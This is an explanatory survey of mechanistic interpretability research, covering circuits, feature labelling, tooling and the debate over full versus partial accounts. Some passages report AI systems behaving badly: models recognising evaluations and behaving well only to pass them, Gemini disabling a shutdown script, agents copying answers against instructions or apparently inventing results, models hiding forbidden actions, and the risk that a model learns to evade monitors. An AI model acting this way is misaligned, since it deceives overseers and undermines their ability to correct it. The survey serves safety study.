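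*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four standards of minimality. The network has six parts and combines their on-off outputs with XOR, so the result is on when an odd number of them are on. Part A outputs x2, B and C both output x1, D and E both output "exactly one of x1 and x2", and F is always off. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2.

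| Standard | What the circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | B, D |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer parts | A |

The second example shows why testing parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing either B or C alone spoils the output, but removing both leaves A, which works perfectly. A program that keeps testing single removals until every remaining one spoils the output can need on the order of a million tests for 1,000 parts, and it may still stop with A, B and C all still in place.

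Computing time depends on how long each test takes as well as on the number of tests. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that provably match the network over a continuous range of slightly altered images, so each test required a mathematical proof instead of a few sample runs. On a small image classifier, the search took about 50 minutes on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for sampling. The circuits found by sampling were nearly as large but met the standard only 46.5% of the time. Searching for circuits with a similar guarantee over different replacement activations took about 90 minutes. The networks in these experiments are far smaller than language models.

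Adolfi and colleagues' results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out finding small circuits in particular trained models. The team accepts that real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but thinks the evidence so far suggests otherwise. In practice, programs such as ACDC give up the guarantee and return whatever circuit their search reaches. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another shortcut. Its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of locations the researcher includes, so whether it takes less computation than intervening on the model depends on how much of the model the researcher wants to search.

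### Labelling features automatically

Even when an experiment needs little computing, somebody has to read the results. When Anthropic introduced its attribution graphs in March 2025, it said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each graph takes three hours to read and about a quarter of Anthropic's prompts give satisfying insight, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours of work.

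Labelling every feature by hand would take much longer. At two minutes each, the 30 million features in the first Gemma Scope would take a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people.

OpenAI's 2023 study automated the work of describing neurons, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Then, given only that description and a new passage, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

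Suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predicted activations are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction misses the weaker activation. Correlation also ignores scale, so predicting 0, 0, 4 and 1 would score a perfect 1.

Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of computation, and later projects found tests that need less. In detection, a judge model decides whether the feature is active in a passage, and in fuzzing it decides whether the feature is active on marked tokens. Both tests need only yes-or-no answers, so one request can cover several passages, but neither measures how strongly the feature responds. McDougall and colleagues scored Gemma Scope 2 with detection and found that rarer features tended to be easier to interpret.

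The price fell quickly. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million features from SAEs trained on GPT-2:

| Method | Total | Per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, using Claude | $200,000 | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's program, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |
| EleutherAI's program, using Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

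Labelling 30 million features would cost about $26,000 at the lowest price. Draye and colleagues' software does much of the preparation in one pass through the text, collecting each feature's strongest examples while it computes the activations.

Labels that cost little to produce can still take a long time to read. With 100 active features per token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 labelled activations, many of them about punctuation or grammar. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson reduced this number by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. The same reply then has about 100 active features in total.

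In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging also loses detail. A judge model picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time using ordinary features, but 74% using averaged ones. It chose the averaged features as a complete description in 77% of comparisons, but this result is harder to interpret because the judge may be biased towards descriptions that read like a summary.

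### Research agents and remembered answers

Unlike a labelling program, which follows a fixed procedure, an agent can decide which experiment to run next. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues used agents that did this to describe neurons. Researchers could test those agents' descriptions on the model itself.

Reproducing a published circuit is a weaker test, since the agent's model may have been trained on the paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined two systems built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. One of them did useful research, testing its hypotheses on new prompts and revising them. But the model also showed signs of having learned some of the published findings in training. Where it hadn't, it could often make a plausible guess at a part's function, and the guess closely resembled the function given in the paper.

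Most explanations avoided the papers' own terms, and even the reproductions of familiar findings contained mistakes, so the evidence doesn't suggest simple copying. But it does make the scores hard to interpret, because an agent that guesses "this copies names" can receive the same mark as one that reaches the same answer by carefully testing the head. The small number of well-studied circuits makes this worse, since researchers have reference answers for exactly the cases that agents are most likely to have read about.

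*ReplicationBench* (2025) measured the problem by taking away the ability to run experiments from agents that reproduce astrophysics papers. The agents still gave the right answer in up to about 9% of cases without any computation. When the papers still showed the key numbers, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them, against instructions.

The same control would work for circuit research. If an agent correctly labels 8 of 10 heads with access to the model and 6 of 10 without it, the experiments account for only two of the right answers, and a score of 80% overstates what the agent discovered. Testing agents on networks with newly planted circuits would provide another check, because no paper describes those circuits.

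Evaluators also need to run an agent's code. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an agent that reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the model, but three repetitions gave 0.72, a modest difference. In a more serious case, the evaluators could not find the code for training probes or for the adversarial tests. They suspected that the agent had invented results, possibly from its memory of existing work. An agent that produces a report in an hour may still leave a researcher with several hours of checking.

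### What neuroscientists pay for a wiring diagram

Anyone who downloads a model gets its complete wiring, whereas neuroscientists have to reconstruct a brain's wiring from thin slices of tissue. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people corrected its mistakes. The corrections took an estimated 33 person-years, or nearly half an hour per neuron. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, they cost $3.3 million, not including the microscope work.

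The MICrONS project, which published its main results in April 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The tissue contains about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. The team also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. More than 150 researchers took part, and the US intelligence community's research agency put about $100 million into the wider programme.

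The mouse images take up about 1.6 petabytes, a small fraction of what Google stored for Gemma Scope 2. Google needed more storage because it saved the activity of every layer on billions of tokens, whereas most of the mouse data is a single, very detailed picture of the tissue.

The comparison with neuroscience is closer for labour. If checking the label of an artificial neuron took as long as correcting a fly neuron in a brain map, checking all 4.7 million in GPT-3 would take about 1,100 person-years. Neuroscientists have also had to leave much of this work undone. In the mouse map, people have corrected only a small share of the neurons by hand, and the rest is still largely uncorrected software output.

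## What software and access to models does the work need?

Recording or changing an activation requires software that can interrupt a model partway through a run. Researchers usually do this with a hook, a small function attached to one part of the model. When the run reaches that part, the program passes the part's activation to the function. The function can save a copy or return a different value for the rest of the model to use. Activation patching needs two hooks, one to save an activation from the clean run and one to write it into the corrupted run.

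*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example of changing a model's activations as it runs. A hook on the MLP in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B set three of the layer's neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the", and the model continued with "lie" instead of "truth". This took six lines of code in PyTorch, the programming library that most of these models run on.

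### Rewritten models and original ones

Most researchers download open models from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library contains the code for running them. In that code, the parts of GPT-2 have different names from the parts of Llama, so a hook written for one fails on the other. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda originally developed, solved this by rewriting every model in one standard form. But somebody had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and any mistake meant researchers were studying a slightly different model from the one they had chosen.

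Even a correct rewrite can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Such differences are usually small, but they can change the model's answer when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

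Older versions of TransformerLens also altered the weights on purpose, according to its migration guide. One alteration makes the entries of each vector that a layer adds to the residual stream average zero. This changes the activations but not the output of GPT-2, which subtracts the average anyway before each layer reads the stream. For example, (3, 5, 4) becomes (−1, 1, 0), so a probe that reads the first entry gets 3 from the original model and −1 from the altered one. A probe trained on one version may fail on the other.

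TransformerLens changed its approach in April 2026. The new version keeps Hugging Face's code and weights and adds standard names on top (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families before, and alters the weights only if the researcher asks. At its release, it had no supported way to split a model across several GPUs.

Relying on the original code is also risky because that code can change. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update to the Transformers library that caused bugs in many interpretability experiments without producing error messages. Before the update, layers in Llama and Qwen returned a bundle whose first item was the array of activations. Afterward, they returned the array itself, so code that took the first item could get the activations for only the first prompt. A researcher who meant to zero a layer for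 32 prompts might have zeroed it for one. Dumas's library, nnterp, tests each model as it loads, for instance by checking that attention weights add up to 1 and that interventions change the output. These tests caught the problem on the first day.

Other kinds of model need different tools. *reward-lens* (2026) points out that TransformerLens was designed for models that score every token in a vocabulary, whereas a reward model rates text with a single number. Neo, Zheng and colleagues report in *Spectra* that tools for models that handle images as well as text also lag behind.

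### Sending the experiment to the model

The nnsight library, which reached version 0.8.4 in November 2026, works with any PyTorch model. A researcher writes a block of instructions, such as "set the first layer's output to zero, then save the seventh layer's output", and the library carries them out as the model runs. The instructions have to follow the order of the computation, so a researcher can't use layer 20's activation to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished.

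Since the instructions are separate from the model, a researcher can also send them to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service funded by the National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded and runs such experiments for free. Many users share one copy of a model, and each user's changes affect only their own run. The service returns only what the user asked to save. Saving the residual stream after all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B for a 100-token prompt produces about 413 megabytes. A researcher who needs only the difference between two logits can have the service calculate it and send back one number.

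NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists models with up to 671 billion parameters and counts more than 110 papers that have used the service or nnsight. NDIF's hardware is modest by industry standards. Its most powerful machine has eight H200 GPUs with about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. A trillion-parameter model needs 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would have to run at lower precision or across several machines.

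A German pilot of a similar service shows that one machine can support only a few people. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) gave 16 researchers access to eight GPUs. A single 70-billion-parameter model occupied five of them, and no model could use spare memory on a GPU assigned to another. Users rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day, but activations were slow to download and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed.

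### Shared features and graphs

Training a full set of feature dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use dictionaries that others have trained. SAELens is a library for training and analysing SAEs. Its SAEs work with any model architecture, and researchers can import SAEs from other libraries by writing a short loading program.

Two participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme developed circuit-tracer, the main open library for attribution graphs. It supports open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It needs transcoders already trained for each model, so people mostly trace the models that have them.

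Neuronpedia lets people inspect features and make graphs in a web browser. They can share graphs by link and upload ones made with other software if they follow a common format. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs from a team at Fudan University that include attention, which Anthropic's original graphs left out. These graphs are available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

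Shared code can also spread mistakes. Decode Research's *Releases*, the version history of circuit-tracer, describes a bug fixed in January 2026. Some transcoders have a direct path from input to output alongside their features, and the program ignored this path when it calculated the error nodes. Suppose an MLP's true output was 10, the features predicted 6 and the direct path added 3. The error should be 1, but the program would have reported 4. Before the fix, graphs that used such transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made the transcoders look less complete than they were.

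### What fast inference software hides

Companies run large models on inference servers, programs such as vLLM and SGLang that generate text much faster than ordinary research code. Researchers would like the same speed. *vLLM-Lens*, the April 2026 announcement of a vLLM add-on, reports a test that recorded one layer's activations while a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 responses. The add-on was 8 times faster than ordinary Hugging Face code and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. But its developers ran the test on the cluster they had tuned the add-on for, and a forthcoming version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU. The add-on also reads and changes only the residual stream.

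Many of the techniques that make these servers fast also make hooks harder to use. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains several of them using Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters:

- The server joins tokens from different prompts into one list. If three prompts have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, it processes 12 rows, and row 7 is the second token of the second prompt. Long prompts arrive in pieces, so the recording program also has to track where each piece started.
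- Several GPUs share the work of each layer. Suppose h1 and h2 in the small XOR network were on different GPUs. When both inputs are 1, the first GPU contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes −2. A hook on the first GPU would record 2 before the GPUs combine their results, although the true output is 0.
- The server may record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for later tokens. The replay doesn't call a hook that someone has added in the meantime.

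Attention patterns can be unavailable for a similar reason. The fastest attention code never stores the full table of attention weights, so researchers have to switch to a slower version to see it.

Goodfire avoided some of these problems by recording the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results. It also ran the model on existing text, which is faster than generating new text because the model can process many tokens at once. One machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second. Ten machines could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, compared with nearly a year at 100 tokens per second.

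A very large model also has to be split over several machines. The developers of vLLM-Lens timed a test of three lie-detection probes on 371 examples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2 | 2.0 |
| GPT OSS | 120 billion | 4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3.4 |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5.7 |
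| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4.4 |

With suitable software, anyone who has 16 such GPUs can now quickly test a probe on a trillion-parameter model. Researchers who want to look inside particular layers need access to more than the residual stream. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's new software, which is also built on vLLM and has 34 standard points for reading or changing activations. Lin's team compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other tools.

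Mixture-of-experts layers add another difficulty, because an expert's neurons have activations only for the tokens that the router sends to it. If a model uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, the average expert receives one token in 16, so collecting a million activations from it takes about 16 million tokens. Patching can also fail if a token goes to expert 3 in the clean run and expert 5 in the corrupted run, because the corrupted run then has no expert 3 activation to overwrite. The researcher could force the router to use expert 3, but that would be a second intervention. Even a rounding difference can send a token to another expert when two have nearly equal scores. In late 2025, nnterp still couldn't read the router's scores, and Dumas listed adding this as future work.

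### Closed weights

None of these tools helps an outsider study a model whose weights are private. The strongest models are available only through interfaces that return text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no activations. So outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude and have to try the same methods on open models. When Nanda and two colleagues failed to reproduce some of the Jacobian lens results on Qwen, they couldn't run their code on Claude to check whether they had failed because Qwen is a weaker model.

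Laboratories can share their methods without sharing their models. Anthropic's Fellows released circuit-tracer, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for the J++ lens with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. Outsiders can use these releases to check whether a method works, but not to check a particular claim about Claude.

NDIF has access only to open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues propose that companies offer a similar service for their own models, so that researchers could send in experiments and receive the results while the weights stayed with the company. They cite Bucknall and Trager, who argued in 2023 for research interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do.

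Such a service would have to limit what it returns, because activations can reveal weights. Many parts of a model compute y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. If x has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent pairs of x and y are enough to solve for W, apart from rounding errors, and a researcher could collect those pairs from a few thousand tokens of text. A company could reduce this risk by returning only summaries, such as how much an ablation changed the score of an answer. Summaries would be enough for many patching experiments, but outsiders would need the activations to train an SAE on their own computers.

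### Choosing a model to study

Even among open models, researchers have tended to study weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers in 2024 and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Some groups now work with trillion-parameter models, but the largest model that circuit-tracer supports has 27 billion parameters.

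Small models have practical advantages, though these don't make them more similar to the models people use. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop and has circuits that researchers have already studied. The Pythia models come with copies saved throughout training, so researchers can see when a mechanism appears. Gemma has ready-made dictionaries and transcoders.

Some behaviours may be absent from small models, so researchers who study only those models could miss them. The announcement of vLLM-Lens cites work by Read and colleagues, who in 2026 found signs that Kimi K2.5 could recognise when it was being evaluated and that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations. They did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

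Closed models may also differ in ways that outsiders can't see. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Testing several open models from different companies gives better evidence than testing one. But even if a mechanism appears in all of five randomly chosen model families, at the 95% confidence level it could be missing from up to 45% of all families, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Open models are not a random sample of all models, so the real uncertainty is greater.

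Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they study worms, flies or mice to learn about humans. Mammals inherited many brain structures from common ancestors, which helps researchers generalize from mice to humans. Language models have no common ancestor in that sense, but many have similar architectures and training text. It is therefore reasonable to look in a closed model for a mechanism found in an open one, though confirming that it is there requires access to the closed model.

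### Atlases and file formats

The Allen Institute's standard mouse brain atlas averages more than 1,600 brains, and laboratories can align their own images with it to report locations in the same coordinates. Neural network researchers can identify a neuron by its exact address within a model, such as neuron 5,490 in layer 16, but the same address in another model refers to an unrelated neuron. Standard names for hooks help researchers find the same kind of part in both models, but they don't show which neurons, if any, do the same job.

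Neuroscientists also have a standard file format, Neurodata Without Borders, which stores recordings together with details of the equipment, stimulus and timing. Neuronpedia's format does something similar for attribution graphs, but raw activations need their own description. A usable record would identify the exact model and tokens, the numerical precision, the software version and any changes to the weights. If the record left out changes to the weights, another researcher couldn't tell whether (−1, 1, 0) came from a different input or was (3, 5, 4) after TransformerLens had subtracted the average.

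## Should researchers seek a full account or useful partial ones?

In 2023 the long-term hope was still to understand whole models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his group's work on superposition as a foundation and expected to deal with larger models later. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had turned to narrower goals.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims at near-complete reverse engineering. It now picks problems that bear on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Each project needs a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models that stands in for the real goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, researchers can give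 a current model an aim and see whether colleagues who haven't been told about it can discover it.

The team's reasons include many of the obstacles researchers have met when studying circuits and dictionaries, such as superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team adds that models increasingly work as agents, which use tools over many turns, so there is far more computation to explain than in one next-token prediction.

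### The harmful-intent experiment

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to improve their reconstruction of activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure about whether SAEs were useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a more direct test of how well probes could detect harmful intent in user prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A plain linear probe can use every direction in the activations, including ones that reflect coincidences in the training data. A probe limited to a few readable features should be less likely to rely on those coincidences.

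To make the task difficult, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards, to some harmful prompts. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as requests only to count the words in a harmful request. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The hardest test had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

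| | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss in performance when the probe reads the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, after fine-tuning the SAE on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe separated the two classes almost perfectly even on unfamiliar prompts (an AUROC of 1 is perfect). Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features could, and they also did well on similar prompts, but they did worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The lower rows of the table show that the SAE's reconstruction lost some information about harmful intent, and that this loss mattered about 27 times as much on unfamiliar prompts as on similar ones. This may partly explain the result.

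SAEs did help clean the data. One feature was among the best at separating the two classes because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers removed clues like this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well.

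The experiment doesn't show why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may be one that these SAEs failed to learn. Smith and colleagues did not consider the result decisive on its own, but they cut back their SAE research because other groups had also reported disappointing results, including those for steering in AxBench.

### Useful results without a full explanation

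Google DeepMind took its main example of the new approach from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The team did not need to know how Sonnet recognised a test, and SAE features did no better than this simple vector.

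The 8% figure still needs careful interpretation. If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the behaviour that the subtraction seemed to reveal. DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened but say that such experiments should check for it.

In another investigation, DeepMind's team did not need the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did, Gemini always complied. The team now recommends trying prompts, probes and steering for a few days before building anything more complicated. It also reviews open-ended projects after about two weeks.

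One reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics in advance, least of all within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns instead that researchers will keep whichever method does best in comparisons, even if it explains nothing, because methods that look inside a model require extra resources yet have to compete with methods that don't. DeepMind's proposal partly allows for this, because a proxy task can test an explanation. For example, a researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives someone could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it. But many useful tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, don't require an explanation, and a team that chose only those could easily stop looking for one.

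### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult to produce. The team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

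This work has become more urgent as models have changed. Developers supervise models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, but newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and its output may not reveal this.

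Translating activations into text has proved easier than explaining whole mechanisms. Tools that do this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. Lindsey doesn't call them a primary line of defence because they are not yet reliable enough. For instance, the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes produce false details.

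An unreliable monitor can still be valuable as a second one. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning, another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of incidents. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same incidents. The value of adding an activation monitor therefore depends on whether it catches incidents the other misses, as well as on its own accuracy.

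### The case for a full account

Partial methods are much better at finding a problem than at showing that there isn't one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

The small XOR network shows why a more complete account could reveal behaviour that experiments on ordinary inputs miss. Suppose it has an extra hidden unit, g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 5), with an output weight of 10. When the inputs are 0 or 1, g is always 0, so recording, removing or patching it reveals nothing. When both inputs are 3, g is 1, and the output changes from −4 to 6. Someone who has accounted for every weight will find this behaviour even if they never thought to try an input of 3.

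Testing a model's behaviour has the same weakness. A model that misbehaves in 1 conversation in 1,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of behaving well in all 3,000 randomly chosen test conversations. Over a million conversations, it would misbehave about 1,000 times. This calculation applies only to conversations like those in the sample.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger that shows the program's whole state can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Engineers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

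Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace real activations with ones predicted from an explanation, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he knows of, so there is plenty of room for progress. But a more rigorous circuit may look no more impressive than an older one, which gives researchers little reason to publish it.

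Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary sentences has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. OpenAI trained these models to have simple circuits, which Gao acknowledges complicates the comparison, so the difference overstates the progress in understanding ordinary models. He hopes researchers can next produce a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what they learn to make an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

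A reply to the essay argues that a full account is almost certainly out of reach, because no person can hold all the detail that a model has absorbed from the world. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out a hidden part elsewhere in the model that could overturn the answer. Researchers could settle for strong but imperfect arguments, but then it is unclear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one of finding useful partial accounts.

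Another reader defends ambitious work without relying on certainty. If developers train a model until an internal warning signal stops firing, the model may learn to evade the signal. If they understood the model more deeply, they could find what triggered the warning and correct that instead.

Cammarata thinks the outlook for detailed understanding may be far better than he had feared. If neurons are already readable, researchers can study the network directly, without dictionaries and the errors they introduce, and AI agents can run many of the experiments. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He calls his improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

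Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how they work together.

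### The objection from complexity

Some critics think mechanistic interpretability is the wrong programme, whether its aims are ambitious or modest. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, attribute its lack of success to "a flawed foundational assumption". They argue that complex systems are hard to compress into short mechanisms, and that researchers should study models from the top down. Top-down research starts with behaviour and large-scale patterns and examines details only where necessary, as a weather forecaster works with fronts and pressure systems instead of individual molecules.

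A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the text of a long book takes up about a megabyte. A book-length explanation would therefore be about two million times smaller than the model. It would have to leave out nearly everything the model has stored, and nobody knows in advance which omissions are safe.

Potts has doubts about Cammarata's essay, but he defends the field against the charge that it has achieved little. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples of practical benefits. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of studying image networks to find a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These cases show that studying a network's insides can be useful, but each came from a partial finding, so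 they don't show that a whole model has a short explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer the objection more directly with their "Explanatory View Hypothesis", which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If they are right, some of the compression happens during training, but researchers have to test the hypothesis on real models.

### Do short explanations exist?

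Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also improve performance. Suppose a million mechanisms contribute to a model's performance, and the nth largest contributes in proportion to 1/n. The largest 1,000 would account for 52% of the total, but reaching 90% would take about 237,000. A short account could then be quite informative, while a nearly complete one would be far too long to read.

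The evidence so far fits this picture fairly well. The sparse models contain short circuits for simple tasks, but in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, even 150 pieces didn't fully account for one pronoun. Larger SAEs also recover concepts that smaller ones left in their errors, so those errors contain at least some meaningful information. The complexity objection therefore looks strong against a short account of a whole model, but much weaker against explanations of particular behaviours.

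### Can partial accounts be trusted on new inputs?

In the harmful-intent experiment, a simple probe worked almost perfectly on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, which is encouraging for partial methods. But people wrote those jailbreaks to get past the model's safeguards, not the probe. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by recognising thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

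Detailed mechanisms have helped researchers predict failures on unfamiliar inputs in at least one case. Gao and colleagues used their circuit for nested brackets to predict that long lists would cause the model to make errors, and the prediction was correct. Supporters of a full account expect this kind of benefit, although the example comes from a small model and a simple task.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked what would happen if each region of possible inputs had its own explanation but no single explanation covered them all. Researchers would then have to recognise when an input fell outside the regions they had studied. To compare full and partial accounts, researchers could train a model to evade a probe and test whether someone who knew the underlying circuit could still detect the behaviour.

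### How much time is there?

The less time researchers have, the stronger the case for useful partial accounts. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results within two to five years in case AGI arrives that soon. Anthropic's new time horizon is even shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could degrade as the technology develops, so developers may need replacements before anyone has a full account of a large model.

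Forecasts for ambitious work differ widely. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and, as Hendrycks and Hiscott report, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious vision was probably dead. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire expresses confidence that researchers can learn to build understandable systems before companies widely deploy superintelligent ones. None of these forecasts is based on a measured rate of progress towards explaining a whole model.

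AI agents could make a full account more feasible by doing much of the work. They have already described the neurons of a 35-billion-parameter model, but labelling a model's parts is easier to automate than working out how those parts produce an answer. The progress that makes agents better researchers also produces new models to explain, so faster research doesn't guarantee that researchers will catch up.
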